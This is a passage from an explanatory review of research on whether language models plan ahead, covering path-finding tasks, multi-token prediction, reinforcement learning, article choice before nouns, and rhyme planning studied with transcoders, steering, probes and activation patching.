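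In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed the shortcut by training models to write only the first node. They trained each model on a single path length, so it could not learn from shorter paths first, and increased the length from one model to the next until a model failed.

| Model | How it learned the task | Longest path it could handle |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 steps |
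| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning switched off | examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

These figures are generous because a length counted if the model did detectably better than chance with at least one number of paths. GPT-5.4's result may understate what the model could learn, since Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune it.

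The small transformer failed on four-step paths even though there was no shortcut to learn. Many of Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs also had four-step paths, so removing the shortcut might not have been enough for small models there. This supports the other half of their argument, that the first step alone gives too little feedback to learn from.

The models had more trouble discovering the procedure than carrying it out. No model trained on paths of six, seven or eight steps did better than chance, but some models trained on shorter paths could handle up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on easy and hard problems together could search at least 15 steps ahead. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out the backward search before answering, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training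 updates.

Ending a sentence on "apple" requires much less depth, because getting from "apple" back to "an" takes one step. Pretraining text also contains dependencies of many lengths, so it resembles Saparov and colleagues' mixed training more than a set of problems that all require six steps.

### Training on several future tokens

In *multi-token prediction*, a model learns to predict several later tokens at once. One common design adds extra output layers, called heads, that all read the same hidden state. With $k$ heads, the loss at position $i$ is the average of the heads' separate losses:

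$$\ell_i = \frac{-\log q_1(x_{i+1}) - \log q_2(x_{i+2}) - \dots - \log q_k(x_{i+k})}{k}$$

Here $q_2(x_{i+2})$, for example, is the probability that the second head gives to the token two places ahead, after the model has read the text up to position $i$. With $k = 1$, this is ordinary next-token training. After training, the model can write one token at a time with the first head and ignore the others, so any benefit comes from how training the extra heads changed the shared layers. The method makes what would have been pre-caching part of the present task.

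In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on star graphs with two paths of five nodes each. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50 percent accuracy however much data they had. Models trained to predict one additional token reached 100 percent after half a million examples.

Huang and colleagues explain this mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer and paths of only three nodes. At the start node, the first head predicts the middle node and the second head predicts the goal. The second head's task is easy because the goal is already in the prompt, and learning it trains the first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the edge that leads there and identify the middle node. With next-token training, the feedback to the two layers is entangled, which makes this combination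 hard to learn. Huang and colleagues also found the same attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger graphs.

They used binary trees to test whether the extra heads help only by removing the shortcut. In these trees, the path divides at every node before the goal, so looking up the next edge is never enough. Next-token training now improved with more data or a larger model, but multi-token training still did better in most cases, especially with little data or a small model.

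The benefit varied widely on other tasks. On logical formulas like those in Lin and colleagues' proof, where the model has to find values that make the formula true, accuracy rose from 10 percent with next-token training to 87 percent when the model predicted seven tokens at once. On Countdown, a puzzle where the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, it rose only from 60 to 65 percent. Some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, were trained with a version of this method rather than on the next token alone.

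### How far ahead the hidden states look

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of training by looking inside the models. They trained models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small and asked how much the hidden states from the prompt reveal about the states from which the model later picks each token. Their measure was *mutual information*, which is zero when two variables are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other:

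$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Hidden states contain too many numbers to estimate these probabilities directly. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore trained a separate network to summarize each set of states as one of a limited number of codes, and counted how often each pair of codes occurred together.

The results depended heavily on the task. With sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's states carried the most information about the first token the model wrote, and the mutual information fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In a path-finding task, the mutual information did not fall steadily. When two nodes lay between the start and the goal, the prompt's states carried more information about the second node than the first. This would fit models that work backward from the goal, but the second node may also just be easier to predict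 because it is next to the goal. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Like a probe, it cannot show that the model uses the information.

They also tested *branch awareness*, whether a model keeps track of good alternatives to what it writes. Each graph had two correct paths and one decoy that did not reach the goal. For the graphs a model solved, they divided the prompt's mutual information with the unused correct path by its mutual information with the decoy. A ratio above one means that the model's states contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

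| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

On short paths, this is good evidence that the hidden states distinguish an unused solution from a dead end. The next-token result on long paths is harder to interpret. If the decoy begins at the start node, as the correct paths do, a model that picked one of the three paths at random and then followed its edges would be right about 67 percent of the time, but this model was right only 60 percent of the time.

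Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' result, because Huang's largest gain on graphs came from a task that models could not learn at all from next-token training. Next-token training already worked well on the short paths in Ustaomeroglu's study, so there was little for the extra heads to improve.

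### Scoring the whole response

In pretraining, someone else has already chosen every word. The model can learn to predict an author who plans, but it never gets credit for choosing a word that makes a good ending possible. In *reinforcement learning*, it does. The model writes complete responses, a person or a program scores them, and the training software makes the tokens in high-scoring responses more likely. In its simplest form, the update follows the gradient of the average score $R$:

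$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - b) \sum_t \nabla \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score for that prompt. Since $R$ depends on the complete text, training raises or lowers the probability of even the first token based partly on how the text ends.

Suppose a response scores one if it ends in "apple" and zero otherwise. The average score after each word is then the probability that the response will end in "apple". In the earlier "She ate" example, the baseline is the overall average of 0.062. "An" scores 0.44 above it, while "her" and "lunch" score slightly below it. Training would therefore make "an" more likely, although it was originally the least likely of the three.

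The feedback is imprecise because every token in a response gets the same credit. Training has to compare many responses to distinguish a word that mattered from one that just happened to be there. If the model almost never succeeds, there is also very little to reinforce. And a high score does not require a plan. A model could learn to end every story with "and then she ate an apple", which would always score one without any preparation in the earlier words.

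Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found recurring passages of this general kind in models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the scores reflect which responses people prefer. They collected 100 responses to each of 80 prompts from tuned models and from the base models, which had only been pretrained, and adjusted the sampling so that the overall variety of wording was similar. On average, about a quarter of a tuned model's responses to the same prompt shared a passage roughly a sentence long.

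Li and colleagues then lined up the responses with a program that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The tuned models' responses shared many passages in the same order, with more varied text in between, and overlapped most near the beginning and the end. Li and colleagues call these passages *anchor spans* and suggest that they act as an implicit outline. The base models' responses showed no such structure. However, this finding is about output, and strong habits could produce the same pattern if each passage made the next one likely.

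Li and colleagues also looked for preparation in the hidden states of Llama 2 7B. Linear probes predicted up to three tokens beyond the next one, and they were more accurate for the tuned model than for the base model when each was tested on its own text. But the tuned model's text was easier to predict. When tuned models continued their own text, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. The base model's hidden states also predicted the tuned model's text better than the tuned model's states predicted the base model's. Li and colleagues attribute the better prediction to more predictable text, so the probe results do not show that tuning made the model prepare further ahead.

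In becoming more predictable, the tuned models became worse than their base models at predicting text by other writers, including the kind of chat data that tuning is meant to prepare them for. Further training on such text did not close the gap.

Li and colleagues argue that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Planning is useless if the outcome is random whatever one does, and a model whose next token is very uncertain has little control over what it goes on to write. A model that gives its top choice a probability of 0.9 at each step has about a 35 percent chance of writing its top choice ten times in a row, compared with about 3 percent at 0.7. Returning to familiar passages that have scored well before keeps a model out of situations where it can't predict what it will write.

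This argument seems too strong for ends like "apple", which a writer can reach through many sentences. A model that followed the conditioning formula would always reach the end without narrowing its choice of sentences. Using anchor spans may be an easy way for a model to score well, but it doesn't need them to reach a fixed end.

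## How a planned word changes the words before it

Choosing between "a" and "an" in English is a very small case of writing toward a word. A model has to write "an" if it is about to write "accountant" and "a" if it is about to write "therapist". The article is a single word with only two forms, so researchers can test forward and backward planning much more cleanly here than in a whole sentence.

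A model can get the article right without settling on one noun. Once it is clear that an article comes next, the correct probability of "an" is the total probability of all the words that could follow the article and begin with a vowel sound:

$$P(\text{an}) = \sum_{w \,\in\, \text{vowel-initial words}} P(w)$$

Suppose the next noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with 0.3 and "auditor" with 0.1. The model should then give "an" a probability of 0.7 as the article before it. To do that, it needs some estimate of the noun before it prints the article.

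### Three tasks with two possible words

Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the Qwen-3 family, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their main task, the model continues one of 458 descriptions of professions and everyday objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Each prompt starts with one solved example, because otherwise the models continue with something other than an article. The other two tasks work the same way with a verb and with Spanish articles.

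| Task | Example | Results for the less common form |
|---|---|---|
| a/an | "Someone who handles financial records is" → "an accountant" | "an": never at 0.6B and 1.7B, more often at 4B and 8B, over 80% at 14B |
| is/are | "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" → "is 1" | "is": failure at 0.6B and 1.7B, just below chance at 4B, perfect from 8B |
| el/la | a Spanish description of a sea animal with eight tentacles → "el pulpo" | "la": better with size, but never above 60% |

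The percentages are *recall*, or how often the model chose each form when the sentence required it. Overall accuracy would hide the failures. Of the 458 nouns, 353 take "a", so the two smallest models, which always chose "a", would score 77 percent.

### Features for the planned word

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the larger models chose "an" because of "accountant" by looking for features of the planned word at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote the article. They counted a feature if it made the planned word (or its first part) more likely, or if the word appeared in five of the ten texts that activated the feature most. In Qwen-3 14B, the accountant sentence activated features for accounting. These fed into features that promote words starting with "acc", and then into features that promote "a" or "an".

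The "accounting" features appear to represent the word in general, whether or not the model is about to write it, so they do not seem to be specific to planning.

Hanna and Ameisen then changed these features and measured the probability of the correct article. Where a model had succeeded, they set the features for the planned word to zero, and the probability of "an" fell. Where a model had failed, they multiplied the features by five, and the probability of "an" rose sharply. Multiplying the features also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which often print "a" by mistake. These models evidently have a connection from the noun to the article, but it is often too weak to change the output.

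As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen features active at the same position. Setting those to zero occasionally worsened the results, but multiplying them did not improve the results.

The 4B and 8B models had many active features for the planned word when they got "an" right and notably fewer when they got it wrong. The smallest models had very few in either case, and the 14B model had many in both. So the models differ partly in whether they represent the noun strongly enough before the article. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the weaker models may also have poorer connections from the noun to the article, but they did not test this.

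The results were much weaker on the Spanish task, where changing the features had little effect, mainly because there were few to change. Those few responded to the English word for the animal or object, which is a poor basis for choosing between "el" and "la" because English nouns have no grammatical gender. Qwen-3 may not be good enough at Spanish.

### Why the effect appears for "an" and hardly for "a"

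Neither intervention had much effect on sentences that need "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default. English uses "a" much more often than "an", so a model without information about the coming noun should predict "a". If we delete the planned noun from such a model, it falls back on "a", which is correct for "therapist" but wrong for "accountant".

Hanna and Ameisen found the same asymmetry without intervening on the model. They calculated the share of the prompt's total influence on the output that passed through the features for the planned word. For "an", this share was larger when the model answered correctly than when it made a mistake. For "a", it was larger when the model made a mistake, but the difference was smaller. The share was never large, probably because much of the influence goes to establishing that some article is needed, whatever the noun.

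A correct "a" is therefore almost no evidence of planning. The model may still have represented a noun when it printed "a", since the features for the planned word were about as numerous in both kinds of sentence, but with "a" those features had nothing to correct.

Results on the verb task look similar, with effects on "is" and none on "are", but they are harder to interpret because the models had more features for the planned number when the answer was 1, and they made no mistakes on "are" that an intervention could have corrected.

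### Does "accountant" simply suggest "an"?

The features for "accountant" could raise the probability of "an" without any real planning. A feature affects the output by adding a vector to the residual stream, and the model scores each token by how well that token's vector matches the final state. If the vectors for "accountant" and "an" are similar, anything that promotes "accountant" also promotes "an" a little. If a second mechanism promoted both "a" and "an" whenever an article was due, the similarity would then make "an" the more likely of the two.

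Hanna and Ameisen tested this by repeating the interventions while holding the model's other features at their original values. The features for the planned word could then affect the output directly, but could not activate the features that promote "a" or "an". The effects were much weaker. Setting the planned word's features to zero did less damage, and multiplying them by five worsened the result about as often as it improved it. So a resemblance between the two words cannot explain the whole effect, and much of it depends on the intermediate features.

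*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) suggests what the intermediate step might use. ("A" and "an" are *allomorphs*, two forms of the same unit of language.) The paper identifies a direction in the model's vectors that corresponds to how a word sounds, and finds that the next word's component along this direction causally affects the choice of article. It hypothesizes that the model anticipates the next word and then uses that word's sound. To examine this, the paper maps a hidden state from partway through the network, at the point where the model is choosing the article, to a forecast of the final hidden state one position later. Decoding that forecast gives a prediction of the noun.

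Components that promote a single word are not unusual in language models. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes neurons in the much older GPT-2 that each predict a particular next token, and attention heads that activate them only in certain phrases. For example, some heads activate a neuron that predicts "as" only in contexts like "as early".

In Chinese, a direct association does seem to explain part of the effect. Chinese speakers put a *measure word* between a number and a noun, much as English speakers say "four head of cattle", and the choice depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen used ten sentences that each call for a different measure word, and replaced the features for one planned noun with those for another. Larger models switched to the matching measure word more often, with the rate rising from 20 to 52 percent. When they blocked the indirect routes,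 about half of the effect remained. They suggest that some measure words are so close in meaning to their nouns that the noun's features promote them directly. The test was small, but it suggests that not every kind of agreement works like "a" and "an".

Going from "accountant" to "an" in two steps meets Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning. Someone could fairly object to calling it reasoning, though, because it may be just a slightly longer association.

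### One word or two?

Another explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single item. Many long words consist of several tokens, and few people would call it planning when a model writes the first token of such a word before the rest. If the model has stored "an accountant" in the same way, "an" is just the first part of that item.

Hanna and Ameisen answer with the verb task. It is much less plausible that a model has stored "is 1 dog" as one item, yet features for the number 1 still push the model toward "is". This shows that the effect can occur where a stored phrase is unlikely, though the model might still rely on stored phrases for articles.

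### The right number after the wrong verb

The small models failed the verb task even though they could subtract, because the answer did not affect their choice of verb. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb, every model gave the correct number every time. When they supplied the wrong verb, the small models still almost always gave the correct number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog".

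This doesn't show when the small models calculated the number. The number comes after the verb, so a small model may work it out only after writing the verb, too late to choose between "is" and "are". Or it may work out the number in time but fail to use it to choose the verb. In both cases, the model can do the task without being able to plan for it.

When the larger models, Qwen-3 14B and 32B, read "is" where the answer was not 1, they tended to write 1 anyway, to agree with the verb. Similarly, models above 4B produced the intended noun over 80 percent of the time after the right article, but even the best did so only 30 to 40 percent of the time after the wrong one. So a model may drop a planned noun when the preceding text doesn't fit it. This is useful because sampling can pick an unlikely token at any point. A model that planned "accountant" but has accidentally written "a" can still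 switch to "bookkeeper".

### Changing the article from the end of the question

All of these results come from one family of models and depend on features that must be extracted with an auxiliary network. Maar and colleagues instead used steering, a method simple enough to apply to 23 open models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They tested whether steering a model while it was still reading a question would change the article ("a" or "an") in its answer.

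The experiment used pairs of nouns of the same general kind, one taking "an" and the other "a", such as "elephant" and "whale" or "eye" and "heart". Each noun had 13 questions that suggested it without naming it. A steering vector built from the two sets of questions was added at a single token near the end of a new question. The best place to add it was usually the last word, though for some models it was the question mark.

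Steering a model toward "whale" on a question about elephants made it answer "whale" more often, and also use "a" more often and "an" less often. The article shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models. On questions with a clear answer, steered models gave the target noun only a fraction as often as they do on questions where that noun is the answer. Steering worked better on neutral questions such as "What large mammal is endangered?", where both nouns are plausible. Maar and colleagues infer that the plan is probably spread over several positions and layers, so changing one of them is not enough.

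Maar and colleagues found that steering affected the article even in 1B models, while Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 1.7B never chose "an". These results may not conflict, because the studies used different measurements. Hanna and Ameisen recorded only the model's top prediction, so a rise in the probability of "an" from 5 to 30 percent would not count. Maar and colleagues measured how often each article appeared in the answers. They also kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and started every prompt with two solved examples, one with "a" and one with "an". Small models may have a weak version of the mechanism that shows only under favourable conditions.

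A more serious problem with interpreting the steering is that one set of questions leads to "an elephant" and the other to "a whale", so the difference between them may include information about the article as well as the noun. The vector could change the article directly, and the model might then choose a noun to match, in which case a planned noun would not have determined the article.

Maar and colleagues addressed this problem in a small test on verbs with Gemma3 27B, the strongest model in their study. A typical question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". The correct answer was always 1 or 3, and they steered the model at the question mark from one number toward the other.

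| Correct answer | Steered toward | Verb changed to match | Number changed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0% |

On the question about the keys, steering produced "is" in 93 percent of cases and "1" in 58 percent. When "is" was added to the prompt without steering, the model never answered "1", so the verb alone did not change the number. The vector must therefore have carried information about the number itself, at least in the cases where the number changed.

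Even so, the evidence is thin, and Maar and colleagues call it suggestive. They had only ten test questions for each answer, so a single question with a rate of 93 percent could account for nearly all of the 9.4 percent average. In the other direction, the verb changed about half the time while the number never did, as we would expect if the model can choose the verb without using a planned number. The control result may also be specific to Gemma, since the larger Qwen models tended to write 1 after a misplaced "is".

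The two studies also disagree somewhat about instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. On neutral questions, Maar and colleagues found stronger steering effects in tuned models than in base models, and suggest that tuning strengthens planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that the effect of tuning depends on the task. Base models were slightly better at choosing "an", and tuned models were much better at choosing "is". They attribute this to the training data, because the descriptions resemble ordinary text, while instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. Their explanation seems better, because how easily a vector moves a model's answer does not directly measure how much the model plans.

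### Planned words in ordinary prose

A sentence that ends in "apple" needs more than the right article before that word, so Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that might prepare a whole phrase. While studying how models complete couplets, they had found a few features that each promote one specific word, such as "night" or "dream", and were active before the model wrote it. They activated these features at three, five or seven times their usual strength while the models continued fragments of children's stories that were 5 to 15 tokens long. They used these fragments because the models were unlikely to have a strong plan already.

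Sometimes the preceding words changed to fit the planned word. One story originally continued "She saw a cat and started to follow it", but with the "night" feature it became "She saw a cat in the night". The "dream" feature often led to "recurring dream" or "American dream", and the "own" feature to "her own".

A continuation counted as a success if it contained the target word, if it was coherent up to that word, and if the words before the target had changed in a way that set it up. A program checked for the word, and Claude judged coherence, agreeing with human judgements in 80 percent of a sample. The researchers judged the setup themselves, on 100 examples per model, because Claude's judgements of it were unreliable.

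Larger models were more likely to produce the word and more likely to adapt the text to it, but their text was no more coherent. Few continuations passed all three tests, only about 10 percent even for Qwen-3 14B. The result also depends on the strength of the steering. If the steering is too strong, the model may insert the word where it doesn't fit or repeat it over and over.

In the successful examples, the preparation covers only a word or two, such as "in the" before "night". The probes Ma and Rui trained on ordinary text reached further, predicting something about tokens several places ahead. The stored-phrase explanation is also stronger here, because "in the night" and "American dream" are common expressions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the features may promote familiar word sequences that end in the target. This would still be backward planning by their definition, but it would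 not help a model build an unfamiliar sentence toward "apple".

Hanna and Ameisen also tried the features from the article task on the same stories. The planned noun often appeared, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. They take this as further evidence that the noun does not promote the article directly. The result also means that the mechanism works mostly where the context already calls for an article, and does not create that context by itself.

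Hanna and Ameisen explain these limits by arguing that backward planning is hard to learn. "Accountant" requires "an" and "night" may call for "in the", so a model has to learn separately how to prepare for different words in different contexts, and it may do so only after it has exhausted easier ways to reduce its loss. Teacher forcing further weakens the training pressure to plan. A model that wrongly predicts "a" incurs a higher loss on that one token, but the training text then supplies "an", and the model can go on to predict "accountant" as if it had planned correctly. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage planning more, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

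## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A model that writes "an" before "accountant" is preparing for a noun one word ahead. In a rhyming couplet, it could prepare a whole line ahead, because the second line has to end on the same sound as the first and still make sense. The model could start the second line without a rhyme and look for one near the end, or it could choose the last word before starting the line and write toward it. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

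Rhymes also avoid the problem with requests like "end on apple", because the rhyming word is usually not in the prompt.

### "Grab it" and "rabbit"

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran the first experiment of this kind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They gave it the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Taking the most likely token at each step, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

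The researchers expected the model to improvise, with features for the sound and features for the topic combining at the end of the line to favour "rabbit". To check, they used a 30-million-feature cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the transcoders in Hanna and Ameisen's work. They then worked back from the word "rabbit" to draw a feature circuit, which they call an *attribution graph*.

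An important part of the graph led back to the line break, the token between the two lines. Features active at "it" activated features for the rhyming sound, which activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. These candidate features then fed into features at the end of the second line that make the model more likely to output "rabbit".

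Lindsey and colleagues then checked the graph by intervening in the model itself. At the line break, they suppressed the features for the planned words and for the rhyme, and injected features for other words and rhymes. These changes strongly affected the probability of the last word.

They also intervened at different tokens, each time suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green", a feature they had found in a different poem. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only there, so suppressing them elsewhere unsurprisingly did little. The result for "green" is more informative, because the researchers added that feature themselves and it still had no effect at any other position.

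### Words that lead to "rabbit"

The evidence so far shows forward planning. To look for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph for the word "like" in the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the line break promoted features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model instead wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which doesn't need a comparison because hunger can literally be a habit.

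This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems and let the model write the whole second line. The line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model had originally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither word rhymes with "light", so the injected word overrode the rhyme.

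The 70 percent measures only how often the line ended in the intended word. It doesn't measure how well the rest of the line led up to that word, which varies among the published successes. A line about a bot named Claude became "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads up to "green". One of the successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare" instead.

### How far the Haiku result goes

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They say this may be because the transcoder has no feature for some of the planned words, or because the model doesn't always plan. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it shows that Haiku can plan a rhyme but not how often it does.

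The researchers say attribution graphs gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as existence proofs from a biased sample.

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment, because the model's weights are not public. Researchers can train a similar transcoder for an open model, but Maar and colleagues cite an estimate that this takes days on a top-end graphics processor for one model of modest size. This is one reason they and others looked for simpler methods.

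### Changing the rhyme in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues used the same steering method as in their test with articles. They chose ten *rhyme families*, groups of words that share an ending sound, such as "-ing", "-ight" or "-oat". For each family, they had Claude write 105 first lines and kept 20 for testing. They steered from one family toward another at a single token near the end of the first line, and generated 50 second lines for each test line.

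In one of their examples, from Gemma2 9B, the first line ends in "a bird's wing", and the model normally continues "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward the rhyme "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models. In nearly all of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the model normally rhymes. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly anyway. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word.

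Maar and colleagues treat the result at the last word of the first line as evidence of forward planning in every model, but the evidence is weak because that word sets the sound the second line has to rhyme with. If the first line ends in "brick", the model has to represent how "brick" sounds somewhere, and that token is the obvious place. A vector that replaces "-ick" with "-ain" there may only make the model treat the first line as if it had ended in "pain". The second line would then rhyme with "pain" whether the model planned the rhyme in advance or chose it at the last moment.

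The line break is a better place to test because it has no sound of its own. If changing the model's state there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to that token.

### Does the line prepare its own ending?

Maar and colleagues have a cleverer test for backward planning. They take a second line that a model has written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", and remove its last word. They also remove the first line, so the model has no rhyme to match. Then the model fills in the missing word. If it tends to write "trick" or another word in "-ick", the earlier words in the line must have made that ending likely.

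Every model did this more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other rhyme families turned up. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one. This helps rule out topic as the explanation. A first line about the night might lead to a second line ending on "light" because of its topic alone, but steering changes the rhyme while the first line stays the same.

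Another explanation is harder to exclude. A model that improvises could keep writing until a rhyming word happens to fit, and end the line there. The words just before the rhyme would then suit it, and the test would count this as preparation even though no plan had influenced them.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion with Qwen-3 models, a family that Maar and colleagues also tested. They had Qwen-3 32B write couplets on 43 topics and kept 985 first lines, so the models had probably not memorized the poems. The larger models completed more than half of the couplets with a proper rhyme. The 14B model did so about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent if rhymes that match only in the vowel, such as "craze" and "page", also count.

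They then drew feature circuits for up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one of these, the first line ends in "stayed" and the model's second line is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The typical sequence in the larger models was:

1. While reading the first line, the model activates features for the rhyming sound at its end.
2. It begins the second line with little sign of planning.
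3. About halfway through or later, features for "near the end of a line of poetry" become active.
4. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which activates the rhyming features again in the second line.
5. The rhyming features stay active until the model writes a word that rhymes, and other features then end the line.

So the sound is available from the start, but the model mostly looks it up when it needs it.

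To test whether the rhyme sound influences the words leading up to the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyming features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different, randomly chosen rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, and the wording of the second line also changed. The new wording might not have prepared for the new rhyme, so they removed the last word from both the original and the changed line, steered the model toward the new rhyme, and had it complete each one. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both, so the line written under steering was no better suited to that rhyme than the original.

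Without steering, the original lines led back to the original rhyme nearly 100 percent of the time, and the altered lines only about 60 percent. The first figure was bound to be high because the researchers included only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully, so the difference may not show that the wording of the original lines set up their rhyme.

The two studies may disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and steered the model while it chose the last word. The first line and the steering both pushed the model toward the rhyme, so a little preparation earlier in the line might have made no measurable difference. Maar and colleagues removed both influences, so their test is more sensitive. Hanna and Ameisen's rules for finding rhyming features also missed many of them, because Qwen-3 often represents the vowel and the final consonant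 separately. Their intervention may therefore have changed only part of any plan the model had.

Both sets of results fit a model that prepares only the last few words of a line. Writing "in a golden" just before the rhyme is enough to lead to "light". This would make the rhyme easy to guess in Maar's test, and it resembles the local features for words like "night" that Hanna and Ameisen found in a small minority of couplets. There is some evidence of earlier effects in a Gemma3 27B couplet, where steering changed the most likely next word right after "Now", the first word of the line, though it barely moved the probabilities as a whole. The rhyme influenced that early prediction, but the new word may not have made the rhyme easier to reach.

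### Finding the rhyme at the line break

Probes can detect the rhyme at the line break in many more models than can be steered there. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on completions of 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 more. They compared probes that read the hidden state at the line break with probes that read it one token later. The first kind should do better if the model gathers information about the rhyme specifically at the line break.

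The difference was too small to distinguish from zero in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, but clearly above zero in the largest model of each family. Gemma-3 showed a difference at every size, rising from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. The rhyming word came eight tokens after the line break on average, a distance at which the researchers' probes on ordinary text had been useless.

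If the line break attends strongly to the last word, its state will contain the sound of that word, so a probe could succeed even if later computation doesn't use the sound from that position. Ma and Rui therefore tested the same positions with activation patching. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". The two words mean nearly the same thing, so a patch that switches the rhyme is unlikely to work by changing the topic. In a successful case, the first line ended in "fright" but the patched model completed the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear".

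The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they replaced the states in all layers at one token.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B clearly used the information at the line break. In each of the other 13 models, patching there switched the rhyme at most 7 percent of the time.

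Patching one layer at a time shows how the information moves in Gemma-3 27B, which has 62 layers. In the early layers, patching the last word switches the rhyme and patching the line break does nothing. Around layer 30 this reverses, apparently because the model has by then copied the sound to the line break. Patching the line break has the largest effect at layer 33, where it switches the rhyme in 63 percent of samples.

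That figure comes from only five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. The rates for single pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent, and the confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 percent. The evidence for the location is stronger, because Ma and Rui found the same reversal when they repeated the test with steering vectors and many more prompts. In that test, steering at the line break in layers 30 to 40 produced the new rhyme 85 to 95 percent of the time.

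Their patching experiments can't show backward planning because the prompts already contained the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so no plan could have influenced those words. Patching the states at these words had no effect on the rhyme. The rhyme seems to stay at the end of the first line until the model uses it, and the opening words of the second line do not carry it forward on their own.

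### The attention heads that carry the rhyme

Two studies found attention heads that carry the rhyme from the first line to the second, each for a different part of the route.

In Gemma-3 27B, Ma and Rui looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. They ranked heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word. Three heads attended almost exclusively to that word. Replacing the output of any single head, or of the top three together, had no measurable effect. Replacing the outputs of the top five, all in layers 28 and 30, switched the rhyme in 46 percent of samples.

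They then used a stricter procedure called *path patching*. They ran the original prompt with only the state at the last word changed, and recorded what each of the five heads passed to the line break. In a second run, they inserted these outputs and changed nothing else. The rhyme switched in 57 percent of samples, which is about 90 percent of the effect of replacing the entire state at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect. Adding more heads to the five lowered the rate, which fell to 32 percent with 15 heads. The 90 percent figure is rough because it rests on the same five pairs.

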